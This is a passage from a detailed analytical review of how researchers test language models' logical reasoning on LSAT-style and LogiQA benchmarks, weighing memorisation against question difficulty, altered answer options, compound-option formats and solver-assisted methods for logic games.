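Memorisation is a less likely cause than it first appears. The English text of LogiQA 2.0 dates from late 2021, after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't have memorised that wording unless OpenAI added it during later fine-tuning. Its training data could have included the older English translation or the Chinese originals, and it scored almost as well on the Chinese version of the test (70.56). But for those to help on the English test, it would have had to recognise many of the questions in a new translation.

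RoBERTa's results are even harder to explain by memorisation. It dates from 2019, before any of the English translations existed, so it can't have memorised the test from the web, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it only on the training split. Its score fell by 15.54 points, which is 1.8 points more than GPT-4's fell, with a standard error of about 2.5 on the difference. There is therefore no sign that GPT-4 lost more than RoBERTa.

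This doesn't prove that the 2022 exam was harder. RoBERTa was trained on older exams, so it may have learned patterns that worked on the older test questions but not on the new ones. If GPT-4 was also trained on older exams, its score could have fallen for the same reason, which would be task exposure rather than contamination. The best comparison would be a capable model trained on neither the older exams nor the new one, but there wasn't one in 2023. The open models without special training, Falcon-40B and a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, scored between 17 and 24 per cent on both sets. Liu and colleagues note that these models' scores hardly changed, but they were already no better than guessing and had little room to fall.

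LogiQA22 has far fewer questions than LogiQA 2.0 about whether a thing belongs to a category, and more that depend on "if", "only if" or "or". On LogiQA 2.0, GPT-4 got 95.04 per cent of the category questions right, about 62 per cent of those involving "if" or "only if", and 27.03 per cent of those involving "or". At those rates, replacing a fifth of an exam's questions, all about categories, with "or" questions would lower GPT-4's score by nearly 14 points, which is the whole difference between its scores on the two sets. The actual change was spread over several types, and some questions belong to more than one, so this calculation shows only that a different mix could explain much of the fall.

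People, however, did almost as well on the new questions. Five of the researchers answered 150 questions from LogiQA22 and averaged 83 per cent, against the 86 per cent reported for LogiQA 2.0. The similar scores may not mean that the exams were equally hard, because different people answered the questions, and researchers who study logic questions for a living may be unusually good at them. A change in the mix of questions would also affect people's scores less if people, unlike GPT-4, are about equally good at all the types.

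Difficulty varies between years in other exams too. On the Indian engineering exam, GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the 2023 paper, which was new, and 0.396 on the older ones. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* treats this small difference as evidence that contamination was low, but also notes that some older papers, such as the 2017 paper, were easier.

A new dataset can also contain old questions, so its release date can be misleading about whether a model has seen them. Liu and colleagues counted AR-LSAT among the newly released datasets and took GPT-4's low score on it as a sign that the model struggled with unfamiliar data, but its questions come from LSATs held between 1991 and 2016. Deng and colleagues make the same point about TruthfulQA, much of which comes from Wikipedia and other public websites.

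QwQ-32B, a 2025 reasoning model whose scores appear in a later version of *GLoRE*, did equally well on both sets. Either contamination or better reasoning could explain this. Liu and colleagues had put LogiQA22 and its answers online in April 2023, so QwQ-32B may have trained on them. But if GPT-4 did worse on the new exam because it was bad at questions about "or", a model that can solve those questions should do about as well on both exams.

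The April 2025 LSAT avoids much of this uncertainty. It was new to all the models that Ku tested, and the large ones scored so high that a small difference in difficulty from earlier LSATs hardly matters.

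## Changing the questions to test for memorised answers

When researchers can't check directly whether a model was trained on a test, they can change the test's questions so that a memorised answer is no longer enough, then measure how far the score falls. This works even on closed models. But a changed question may also be harder than the original, or have a form that was rare in the model's training data, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorised anything.

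### Shuffling the options

The simplest change is to reorder the options. In the Flower Bay question, "the leaves are gone" might move from A to C. This detects a model that has memorised only the letter A, but not one that has memorised the wording of the right option.

Bao and colleagues shuffled the options in the validation splits of ReClor, LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0. In another version, they replaced the right answer with "none of the other options is correct". They call the resulting sets ReClor-plus, LogiQA-plus and LogiQAv2-plus. The table gives the percentage of questions that two OpenAI models answered correctly.

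| Questions | Model | Original | Options shuffled | Right answer replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReClor | GPT-3.5 | 57.02 | 57.34 | 19.19 |
| ReClor | GPT-4 | 87.35 | 84.05 | 14.54 |
| LogiQA | GPT-3.5 | 37.63 | 39.46 | 24.49 |
| LogiQA | GPT-4 | 43.24 | 52.83 | 10.07 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | GPT-3.5 | 50.94 | 26.95 | 26.75 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | GPT-4 | 52.30 | 26.16 | 17.31 |

On ReClor, shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-4's score by 3.3 points, which could be chance on 500 questions, and did not lower GPT-3.5's. Neither model can have relied much on memorised answer letters.

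The LogiQA figures are harder to trust. GPT-4 gained almost ten points when the options were reordered, which neither memory nor reasoning explains. The team also changed the instruction for the shuffled questions, which may be the cause. On LogiQA 2.0, both models fell to about 26 per cent, barely above guessing. Memorised answer letters can't explain this fall if LogiQA 2.0 was too new to be in the models' training data, as Bao and colleagues believe.

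A faulty answer key could explain it. If a program shuffled the options but kept the old answer letters, even a perfect model would score about 25 per cent. The option scorer MERIt scored no lower on the shuffled LogiQA 2.0 questions, but option scorers take their input in a different format, so the team may have used another file for it. The results contain at least one other slip. For the two alterations combined, the main table gives each GPT model the same score on LogiQA as on LogiQA 2.0, but a second table gives different scores for LogiQA.

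### Replacing the right answer

Replacing the right answer is a much harder test. In the keyboarding question, the options become: (A) anyone who can't write essays with a word processor has no keyboarding skills, (B) none of the other options is correct, (C) anyone who can't write essays with a word processor can't use a computer, and (D) anyone with some keyboarding skills can write essays with a word processor. The answer is B, because each of the others swaps or negates the halves of an if-then statement without doing both. A candidate could stop after recognising the right option in the original question, but here they can only be sure of B by rejecting the other three.

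GPT-4's ReClor score fell from 87.35 to 14.54 per cent when the right answer was replaced with "none of the other options is correct". Bao and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the datasets in training and never acquired general logical skills. But memory alone doesn't explain a score well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model that remembered the original answer and couldn't find it would, if anything, have good reason to choose the replacement. To score so low, GPT-4 must have tended to avoid it.

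A model trained on many exams could learn to avoid the option "none of the others". Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) say in *None of the Others* that this option is frequent in multiple-choice questions but tends not to be the right answer. Learning to avoid it would be a kind of task exposure, but it would lower the score on altered questions instead of raising the score on the originals.

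Another experiment by Bao and colleagues shows that scores on the altered questions depend heavily on how readily a model chooses the new option. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on LogiQA's training split after altering half of the questions by replacing the right answer with that option and shuffling the order. The model then correctly answered 67.3 per cent of the questions with a replaced answer, but only 4.3 per cent of the original ones. It had evidently learned to pick the new option, which is the right answer to every altered question.

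GPT-4's score on ReClor questions with both alterations rose from 13.12 to 87.66 per cent, without any training, when the team used AMR-LDA to add logically equivalent restatements to the prompt. Bao and colleagues credit the extra logical information, but similar prompts had raised GPT-4's score on ordinary ReClor questions by less than a point. The restatements may instead have made the new option stand out, because "none of the other options is correct" has no if-then statement to restate. If AMR-LDA took the restatements from the original options, they may even have included the missing answer in other words.

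The wording of a catch-all option also affects scores. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes a test of GPT-3.5 on 300 school maths problems with five options each, the last of which was always correct. With the maths unchanged, GPT-3.5 scored 16.67 per cent when that option read "Something else" and 32.33 per cent when it read "None of the above".

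Replacing the answer barely tests models that score each option without seeing the others. MERIt is one of these models, so its 25.8 per cent on these ReClor questions gives almost no evidence of how well it reasons or whether it memorised answers.

Some altered ReClor questions are also doubtful. The headlights question asks which fact would "best" resolve the conflict. Without the option about careful drivers, a candidate might reasonably choose the one about poor visibility as the best of a weak set. Bao and colleagues add a sentence saying that the candidate may answer that no option is correct. This helps, but a candidate could still read "best" as asking for the strongest of the options given.

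### The same alteration on an unpublished exam

If memory of a published test caused these falls, they should nearly disappear on questions that no model has seen. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) tested 16 models on MMLU and on UNED-Access 2024, a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. They used English and Spanish versions of both sets, with the original answers and with "None of the other answers" replacing the correct one.

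In the 2025 version of the study, the models lost an average of 57 per cent of their accuracy on MMLU in English and 50 per cent on the private exam. GPT-3.5 fell from 66 to 9 per cent on MMLU, and from 72 to 14 per cent on the English version of the private exam. It can't have memorised the private exam, so most of the loss must have a cause other than memorisation of the test. The seven-point gap between the averages could reflect exposure to MMLU, but the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty.

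Sánchez Salido and colleagues initially concluded that the models with the largest drops were most likely answering from memory. They also treated differences between original and translated questions as signs of contamination, although the models' scores fell slightly more on MMLU's Spanish translation than on the English original. In 2026, they called the differences between languages minimal and found only partial contamination effects.

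Models trained to reason lost much less. On the private exam in English, o3-mini fell from 92 to 77 per cent, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 60 to 54. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by comparison, fell from 87 to 53. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a similar result on 68 medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost 8.8 percentage points and o3-mini lost 16.2, while four models without such training lost between 26.5 and 38.2.

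### Making "none" wrong as well as right

A fairer test also includes questions where "none" is the wrong answer, because a model that always picks it would otherwise score 100 per cent. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) put this option in every question and made it right in about a quarter of them. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 used the option selectively but too seldom, choosing it in 58 per cent of the questions where it was right and 6 per cent of those where it was wrong.

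Models can also be biased towards choosing "none". When Raman and colleagues hid the questions and showed only the options, reasoning models chose "none" 56 per cent of the time and other models 30 per cent, although it was right only 25 per cent of the time. The reasoning models often treated the exercise as a trick question in their written reasoning.

Even recent models make both kinds of error when they answer without reasoning first. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used questions about long passages and removed the right answer from two in every five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the 11 text models tested, picked a wrong option in 10 per cent of those questions. It also chose "none" in 18 per cent of the questions that still included the right answer. A test in which "none" is always right would miss the second kind of error.

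When leading models use reasoning, the alteration now barely lowers their scores. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues tested twelve models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 6,235 examination questions from much the same sources as LogiEval. The models' scores changed by between −1.9 and +0.7 points when "None of the Above" replaced the right answer, and by between −1.7 and +0.9 points when the options were reordered. These models were clearly not just looking for a familiar right answer. The results don't entirely rule out memory, because a reasoning model that remembers the old answer could notice that it is missing and choose "None of the Above" for that reason.

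### Asking why each option is right or wrong

Kawabata and Sugawara left the ReClor questions unchanged and added new ones about the reasons behind the answers. Their dataset, RULE, has 3,003 subquestions on 943 questions from ReClor's training split (*Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, 2023).

Crowd workers first wrote one sentence for each of a question's four options, explaining why it was right or wrong. Only workers who had scored at least 80 per cent on ten ReClor questions and passed a writing test could take part. Other workers then tried to match each explanation to its option, and the team kept the 3,828 of 4,800 that they matched correctly. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, wrote the subquestions. Three people then tried each subquestion, and the team generally kept it only if at least two got it right.

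For the headlights question, one subquestion might be "Why does the share of drivers who use headlights on clear days not resolve the conflict?" Its options would be the four explanations, one for each original option, and the right answer would be that the number of such drivers doesn't explain why the law fails. The next subquestion would have the same four options but a different right answer.

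The last column of the table shows consistency, which is the share of main questions that a model answered correctly along with all their subquestions. The models that were not fine-tuned on ReClor received an instruction but no examples.

| Who answered | Main questions | All subquestions | Why the right option is right | Why a wrong option is wrong | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
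| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on ReClor | 66.0 | 33.1 | 56.1 | 25.0 | 2.4 |
| UnifiedQA 3B, fine-tuned on ReClor | 66.8 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 26.6 | 1.4 |
| UnifiedQA 3B | 45.5 | 47.9 | 71.6 | 39.4 | 5.7 |
| Flan-UL2 | 56.2 | 65.7 | 84.5 | 59.1 | 14.7 |
| InstructGPT | 64.1 | 62.8 | 89.9 | 53.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70.8 | 58.0 | 88.1 | 47.3 | 14.1 |
| People | 91.5 | 82.6 | 93.0 | 78.9 | 52.9 |

The two UnifiedQA rows are the most informative because they show the same model with and without fine-tuning on ReClor. Fine-tuning raised its score by 21 points on the main questions but lowered it by almost 23 on the subquestions. DeBERTa did as well as InstructGPT on the main questions but only half as well on the subquestions.

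The fine-tuned models hadn't memorised the main questions, because Kawabata and Sugawara left those out of the training data. They suggest that the models relied on superficial features of the options. This greatly lowers scores on the subquestions, because a model that ignores the question text will choose the same explanation for every subquestion on a given passage, and can normally get only one right. With an average of 3.2 subquestions per main question, its score could hardly exceed 31 per cent. The two fine-tuned models scored 25 and 33.

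The models without ReClor training could usually explain why the right option was right, almost as well as people, but not why a wrong option was wrong. Subquestions about wrong options tend to contain a "not", which might have confused the models. To check, Kawabata and Sugawara removed the subquestion and asked InstructGPT which of the four explanations matched a given option. It was correct 89.7 per cent of the time for right options and 31.5 per cent for wrong ones, so negation was not the main problem.

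A model that can't explain why the other options are wrong will also struggle to conclude that none of them is right. InstructGPT correctly answered only 32.0 per cent of the subquestions whose right answer was "None of the above choices", even with five solved examples in the prompt. It scored 40.9 per cent when one of the examples had "None" as its answer and 13.7 per cent otherwise. All these subquestions were new, so the low scores are further evidence that models can avoid "None" without having memorised anything.

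The consistency scores are low mainly because consistency requires about four right answers in a row, so they add little to the other columns. If success on each question were independent of success on the others, those columns would predict a consistency of about 2 per cent for DeBERTa, 15 per cent for InstructGPT and 50 per cent for people, close to what Kawabata and Sugawara found.

The human scores are also somewhat inflated, because they come from majority votes among three answers and the team had already removed most subquestions that people found hard to answer. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so RULE shows how training on ReClor affected models of that period, but it doesn't measure how well current reasoning models can explain their answers.

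### Turning the options into compound statements

Since current models can handle shuffled options and "none of the above", Liu and colleagues devised a harder alteration, LogiHard. It turns a question's four options into numbered statements and offers new options that combine them with words such as "or", "not" and "only". Several of the new options can be right, and the model has to select every correct one.

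In one LogiHard question, either Old Zhang or Old Yan will win a position. If Zhang wins, an overseas project will suffer, and if Yan wins, a domestic project will pause. Only statement III, which says in effect that at least one of these setbacks will happen, follows from the passage. The new options are (A) I or II, (B) not IV, (C) only II, (D) not II, and (E) none of the above. Since neither II nor IV follows, the right answer is B and D.

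The table shows results for the twelve models. "Hard" means questions that Liu and colleagues rated as difficult but left in ordinary form, and "compound" means difficult questions in the new form. The last column gives the difference between the two in percentage points.

| Model | All questions, ordinary form | Hard | Compound | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5 | 82.0 | 69.7 | 38.3 | 31.4 |
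| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 57.5 | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.5 | 63.9 | 31.2 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.5 | 61.8 | 30.0 | 31.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 30.0 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4 | 54.4 | 26.7 | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1 | 56.8 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| o3 | 81.0 | 62.8 | 25.0 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0 | 59.5 | 23.3 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.0 | 65.4 | 18.3 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0 | 72.7 | 16.7 | 56.1 |
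| Qwen3.6-Plus | 78.5 | 51.7 | 5.0 | 46.7 |

The drops range from 25.8 to 56.1 points and average 37. The abstract gives a range of 31 to 56 per cent, but GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 all lost less than 31 points. The abstract's range doesn't match the relative losses either, which run from 45 to 90 per cent of each model's score on the hard questions.

Thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 84.0 per cent on ordinary questions and 79.5 per cent on compound ones. This contrasts sharply with the models' results, but the two groups were tested differently. The volunteers answered the same 30 questions in both forms, so they may have benefited from seeing each question twice. The models answered different questions in the two conditions, usually no more than 60 in each, so their compound scores have a margin of error of up to 12 points either way.

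A program also chose each model's questions one at a time, giving harder ones to models that were doing well, so the percentages partly reflect which questions each model received. Liu and colleagues try to correct for this by estimating each model's ability from the difficulty of its questions. But they set those difficulties with a formula based largely on how Kimi K2.5 reasoned about the questions, instead of measuring how often people or models got them right.

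### Whether compound options defeat memorisation

Liu and colleagues argue that a memorised answer is useless for compound questions. In their formula, a model that has memorised only the right option, without understanding why it is right, has at most this chance of success:

P(correct) ≤ (number of right compound options) / (number of compound options)

For the question about Zhang and Yan, the limit would be 2/5, or 40 per cent. They note that the limit holds only if the model doesn't know how the compound options relate to the original ones. But the model can get this information from the question, because the four statements are printed in it and compound options such as "not IV" and "I or II" are in ordinary English.

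A model that remembers that III was the right option can ignore the passage and treat III as true and the other three as false. Then "I or II" is false, "not IV" is true, "only II" is false, "not II" is true and "none of the above" is false, so the answer is B and D. The same method works for every LogiHard question, because the program that writes the compound options and their answer key uses only which original option was right.

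A model that remembers the right statement can therefore still use it when the options are compound. It then has to take the same second step as a model that worked the statement out. Either can fail at that step, so the drop in performance can't show how a model arrived at its answers to the ordinary questions.

### Weak logic or an unfamiliar format

The second step is a small logic exercise that models should be able to do. Liu and colleagues estimate that it takes about 16 simple operations for a typical question, and the models were allowed tens of thousands of words of reasoning. The instructions also told them to select all the correct options. If they still fail, one could argue that their logic is less reliable than their scores on ordinary questions suggest.

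The errors, however, look more like trouble with the format. Liu and colleagues examined 408 failures and found that the model misunderstood the original problem in only 21 per cent, but failed to turn its understanding into the right set of options in 90 per cent (some failures involved both). In 58 per cent of all compound responses, the model stopped after finding one or two right options, although it had identified others in its reasoning. Accuracy was 31.2 per cent when one option was right and 12.4 per cent when several were.

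In one such case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out what day it was from rules about when five cars may drive. It correctly found that the day was Thursday and that only statement I was true. It also noted that "not III" and "not IV" were true, but selected just "only I" because that option described the whole situation. Its deductions about the cars were sound, but it broke the instruction to select every correct option. Liu and colleagues attribute the habit of stopping early to training mostly on questions with a single answer.

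In another case, the answer key may be wrong. A scholar argues that smoking and drinking may not shorten life, because some ethnic groups that avoid both live five to ten years less than groups that don't. The task is to pick the statement that most effectively challenges this argument. Statement II is that the abstaining groups also have a monotonous, very high-calorie diet, and III is that smoking and drinking are major causes of the two deadliest cancers. Claude judged that both challenge the argument and that II does so more effectively, which matches the original answer. It then rejected the compound option "not III and not IV" because it had judged that III does challenge the argument. This was an error according to the key.

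Claude's reading is at least defensible. LogiHard treats every option except the best one as false, but in an argument question, other options can also be objections, only weaker ones. Liu and colleagues agree in their commentary that III challenges the argument. Deduction questions are similarly ambiguous, because "not IV" has to mean that IV doesn't follow from the passage, but in ordinary logic it means that IV is false. LogiHard's automated checks can't detect these problems, since they test only whether the compound options agree with the key.

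The new scoring also makes it harder to succeed by luck. A random guess among five options is right 20 per cent of the time when one option must be chosen, but only about 3 per cent of the time when one or more can be chosen, because there are 31 possible selections. Some of the drop would therefore occur even if the models reasoned equally well in both forms.

When Liu and colleagues applied LogiHard to 128 MMLU questions, including some on law and medical ethics, accuracy fell from 89.8 to 42.9 per cent. They take this as proof that the method works in any subject. The result also suggests that the drop comes mainly from the form of the options rather than from what the original questions test.

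A control experiment could separate the two explanations. Eltahir and colleagues ran one for their own altered format, in which a model sees several questions at once and has to find each answer in a single pooled list of options. All 18 of their models did worse in this format. The team then replaced the wrong options in the pool with answers to unrelated questions, keeping the instructions and list length the same. The text models did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice, so the format alone hadn't lowered their scores. For LogiHard, an equivalent control would be to tell the models which statement is true and ask only for the compound options. Liu and colleagues report no such control, so their results can't show how much of the drop is due to weak logic.

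### Rewording without a new format

Another way around the problem is to reword a question while keeping its answer and format the same. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) does this with computer-generated puzzles about people standing in a line. For example, "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and the sentences are reordered. The yes-or-no question stays the same, and the main measure is how often a model gets both versions right.

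With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 was right 77.5 per cent of the time on the first version, but it got both versions right in only 56.8 per cent of pairs. Memorised answers can't explain the difference, because a program had just generated the puzzles. GPT-5.4 was steadier when it reasoned at length. Over lines of 4 to 1,024 people, it scored 99.9 per cent on the first version and 99.4 per cent on the second. These scores don't show that GPT-5.4 would be as steady on a reworded LSAT argument. The puzzles are far simpler than exam questions, and a model can sometimes answer from one sentence about a person at the end of the line.

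## Logic games: low scores after training, high scores with reasoning models

The logic games in AR-LSAT are harder versions of puzzles about the order of people in a line, and they provide the best evidence that better reasoning has also raised scores. In 2021, models trained on about 1,600 of these questions did barely better than guessing. In 2023, GPT-4 answered about a third of AR-LSAT questions correctly. By 2025, reasoning models were scoring above 90 per cent.

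### Solving a game by listing the permitted orders

A logic game describes some people or things, the positions they can take and a few rules. Computer scientists call this a constraint satisfaction problem. It has variables (here, each person's position), a range of values for each variable, and constraints that exclude some combinations.

Zhong and colleagues reprint a small game about a piano recital. Five students (Fernando, Ginny, Hakim, Juanita and Kevin) perform one after another. Ginny performs before Fernando. Kevin performs before both Hakim and Juanita. Hakim performs immediately before or immediately after Fernando.

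Without the rules there would be 120 possible orders. The last rule makes Hakim and Fernando a pair that nobody can separate. Ginny comes before Fernando, so she must come before the whole pair, and so must Kevin, who comes before Hakim. Juanita can go anywhere after Kevin except inside the pair. With initials for the names and brackets around the pair, that leaves five patterns:

- G, K, J, (F, H)
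- G, K, (F, H), J
- K, G, J, (F, H)
- K, G, (F, H), J
- K, J, G, (F, H)

The pair can appear in either order, so the rules permit ten of the 120 orders.

One question asks what could be true if Juanita performs before Ginny: (A) Fernando is fourth, (B) Ginny is second, (C) Hakim is third, (D) Juanita is third, or (E) Kevin is second. Only the last pattern puts Juanita before Ginny, with Kevin first, Juanita second, Ginny third and the pair in the last two places. Fernando can be fourth, so the answer is A, and the other four options are impossible.

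About a quarter of AR-LSAT's test questions ask what could be true or false, and about another quarter ask what must be true or false. A statement could be true if it holds in at least one arrangement the rules permit, and it must be true if it holds in all of them. For example, "Ginny performs before Hakim" must be true, even though no single rule mentions both of them.

### Why cues and practice helped so little

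RoBERTa's 23.1 per cent on the games was the best score among the four models that Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned, although the same method had brought it to 55.6 per cent on ReClor. (In *GLoRE*, Liu and colleagues list fine-tuned RoBERTa at 30.90 per cent on the games. That is the score of the Analytical Reasoning Machine, the rule-based program from the original paper, so they may have copied the wrong figure.)

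A shortage of training data can't be the main reason for the low scores on logic games. AR-LSAT does have only about a third as many training questions as ReClor, and *From LSAT*, by Wang and colleagues, reports that they come from just 280 separate games. But the paper's training set for LSAT reading comprehension is almost the same size, with 1,880 questions on 280 passages. ALBERT scored 48.7 per cent on reading comprehension after training on that data alone, compared with 23.0 per cent on the games.

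A better explanation is that the wording of the games gives very few clues to the answer. Each option in the recital question names one student and one place, and each student appears once. The right option is no weaker, longer or more careful than the others. Wang and colleagues also point out that the answer never appears explicitly in the passage, so matching words between the two doesn't help.

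An option scorer also has to produce its score in one pass, without writing down intermediate results, whereas people usually solve these games by drawing diagrams. Ku cites theoretical work showing that by writing out steps, transformers, the type of network behind all these models, can solve some problems that they can't solve in a single pass. This would explain why training on hundreds of solved games helped so little, since the model would still have no way to carry out the search.

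Wang and colleagues tried to build the structure of the games into a model. One version linked each rule to the people and positions it mentions, and scored 24.9 per cent. Another learned to translate the rules into small programs, which a computer then ran, and scored 24.8 per cent. Translation was clearly the weak point. When the second version translated a whole passage at once, its output never exactly matched the human translation, though exact matching understates accuracy a little because some rules have several correct translations.

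### Leaving the search to a program

General language models were much better at translating the rules into formal logic. In May 2023, *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues) and *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues) used them for this step and left the search for a solution to a separate program called a solver.

First, the prompt shows the model a few games with their translations, and the model translates a new one. For the recital, each initial could stand for a place from 1 to 5:

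- F, G, H, J and K are all different
- G < F
- K < H and K < J
- H = F − 1 or H = F + 1
- J < G (the extra condition in the question)

The solver, Z3, then tests the options one at a time. For option A it adds F = 4 and finds a solution (K = 1, J = 2, G = 3, F = 4, H = 5). For option B it adds G = 2. Juanita would then have to be first, but Kevin has to come before her, so there is no solution. If a question asks what must be true, the solver can add the opposite of an option and check that no solution exists. The last step turns the result into an answer letter.

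The solver's search is reliable, so nearly all errors come from the translation. Ye and colleagues used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on code. It scored 22.0 per cent when it answered directly, 23.5 when it wrote out its reasoning, and 35.0 with the solver. Voting among five translations raised this to 37.4, above the 2021 record of 30.9.

Pan and colleagues got GPT-4 from 35.1 to 43.0 per cent. Only 32.6 per cent of its translations ran at all, and 60 per cent of those gave the right answer, so the solver itself contributed 19.6 points. For the remaining questions, GPT-4 fell back on its own written reasoning and got about 35 per cent right, the same as when it worked alone. The whole gain therefore came from the third of the questions where the translation ran. (The comparison may be slightly off. A score of 35.06 fits 81 right answers out of 231, the size of the validation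 split, while 43.04 fits 99 out of 230, the size of the test split.)

Pan and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the solver's error messages and let it try again. The share of translations that ran rose to 39.8 per cent, but their accuracy didn't improve, because error messages identify faulty grammar, not missing rules. If a model left out the rule that Kevin performs before Juanita, the solver would run without an error. It would find that Fernando could be fourth, Ginny could be second and Kevin could be second, so three options would count as right.

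*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this symptom to filter translations. The model drafts up to 20 plans for a game and translates each one. The method then discards every translation that doesn't leave exactly one right option and takes a vote among the rest. With GPT-4 this scored 78.4 per cent, compared with only 45.1 per cent for 20 translations without the filter. The filter relies on the exam's guarantee that one option is right, which is rare in problems outside exams.

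The same GPT-4 scored 35 per cent alone. It could evidently translate most of the games correctly in at least some of 20 attempts, so that low score came largely from failing to work out what the rules imply. In 35 of the 51 games questions it still got wrong, none of the surviving translations gave the right answer. In the other 16, at least one did, but a wrong answer won the vote.

### Reasoning models without a solver

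In April 2025, Liu and colleagues reported scores of 90.01 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.35 per cent for QwQ-32B, both without a solver or any example games in the prompt. The table compares these scores with earlier and later ones. All the models scored without a solver wrote out their reasoning, except RoBERTa.

| Model | Published | Without a solver | With a solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
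| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | April 2021 | 23.1 | – |
| code-davinci-002 | May 2023 | 23.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4 | May 2023 | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | April 2025 | 90.0 | – |
| QwQ-32B | April 2025 | 92.4 | – |
| GPT-4, many translations | March 2026 | – | 78.4 |
| GLM-4-plus | March 2026 | 49.1 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | March 2026 | 83.0 | 93.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | March 2026 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | – | 93.9 |
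| Gemini 3 Flash | March 2026 | – | 95.7 |

The March 2026 figures come from Ni and colleagues. Their score for DeepSeek-R1 alone is seven points lower than the 2025 score. They generally limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which would cut off much of R1's reasoning if they applied the limit here too.

Ni and colleagues also checked the answer key. Of the 230 test questions, eight had the wrong answer marked as correct and one didn't belong to its game. A model that answered the other 221 correctly would therefore score about 96 per cent. Kimi K2.5 scored 95.65 per cent, or 220 questions, without the solver, so adding the solver could barely raise its score.

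By comparison, people scored 59.7 per cent, but those were ten undergraduates with no LSAT training.

### Old games, similar puzzles or longer reasoning

The old games and their answers were certainly available to train on, but they were already online before GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 hadn't learned the answers. In *Lost in the Logic*, Malik (2024) collected 413 logic-game questions from 18 tests, all free online, and GPT-4 got 33 per cent of them right even with worked examples in the prompt. In AGIEval, it scored 80.6 per cent on the LSAT's argument questions, which had been published in the same way.

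The later rise in scores was also uneven. Between GPT-4 and QwQ-32B, the share of wrong answers fell by about half on ReClor, from 12.8 to 6.2 per cent, and by almost nine-tenths on the games, from about 65 to under 8 per cent. Both benchmarks draw on old LSATs, so memorised answers should have helped with both. Something that helps with games in particular would have to explain the larger improvement there, and better search is an obvious candidate.

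This doesn't rule out memorisation, because a developer could have deliberately and repeatedly trained a recent model on AR-LSAT. The eight wrong labels offer a way to check, since a model that had memorised the dataset's answers would tend to repeat those errors, while one that worked the games out would give different answers. The overall scores can't show which happened, and nobody seems to have published models' answers to those eight questions separately.

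Training on similar puzzles is harder to rule out as an explanation for the high scores of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Both may well have been trained on computer-generated puzzles like those Wu and colleagues used to improve a small model.

But high scores that come from this kind of practice can still reflect better reasoning. RoBERTa was trained on real LSAT games and barely improved. A reasoning model that practises on some puzzles and then solves games with different rules and characters has learned a method for handling constraints. An AR-LSAT score doesn't measure how far that method carries over to other kinds of problems.

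Longer reasoning by itself isn't enough either. GPT-4o scored 34.1 per cent on the games with one written solution and 38.4 per cent with a vote among 20 solutions, which together ran to about 40,000 tokens per question. Pan and colleagues suggest that step-by-step answers helped so little in 2023 because models of that time worked forward from the given facts, while these games require trying out a case, finding a contradiction and going back. Ku notes that reinforcement learning that rewards right answers can produce this kind of backtracking.

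Malik's results fit this account. On a subset of 43 questions, GPT-4 scored 70 per cent when it could reflect on its errors and try again. The figure isn't comparable with the others, because a second attempt after an error rules out one wrong option, but GPT-4 could apparently correct many mistakes that it didn't correct unprompted.

Switching reasoning off in the same model is the cleanest way to isolate its effect, because the training data stays the same. Ku did this with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on ten older LSATs. On the argument questions, GPT-5 fell by 3.8 points and Claude by 3.9. Both had been within about two points of a perfect score with reasoning on, so their errors roughly tripled or more. On reading comprehension, Claude lost 0.2 points. Ku's tests contained no logic games, where the loss would probably be larger. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for AR-LSAT.

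Scores depend on the quality of the written reasoning as well as its presence. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, a small model trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, writes in the same style as R1 and at similar length. R1 correctly answered all 50 argument questions on the April 2025 LSAT, while the smaller model correctly answered 54 per cent of them.

### Finding new games

Researchers usually address doubts about training exposure by testing models on a new exam, but the LSAT no longer contains logic games. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the test, reached a settlement in 2019 with two blind people who had argued that the section put blind candidates at a disadvantage because they couldn't draw or use diagrams (LSAC, *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT*). LSAC announced the removal in October 2023 (Sawicki 2023, *LSAT Eliminates 'Logic Games,' Resolving 2019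 Settlement*), and the June 2024 test was the last with games.

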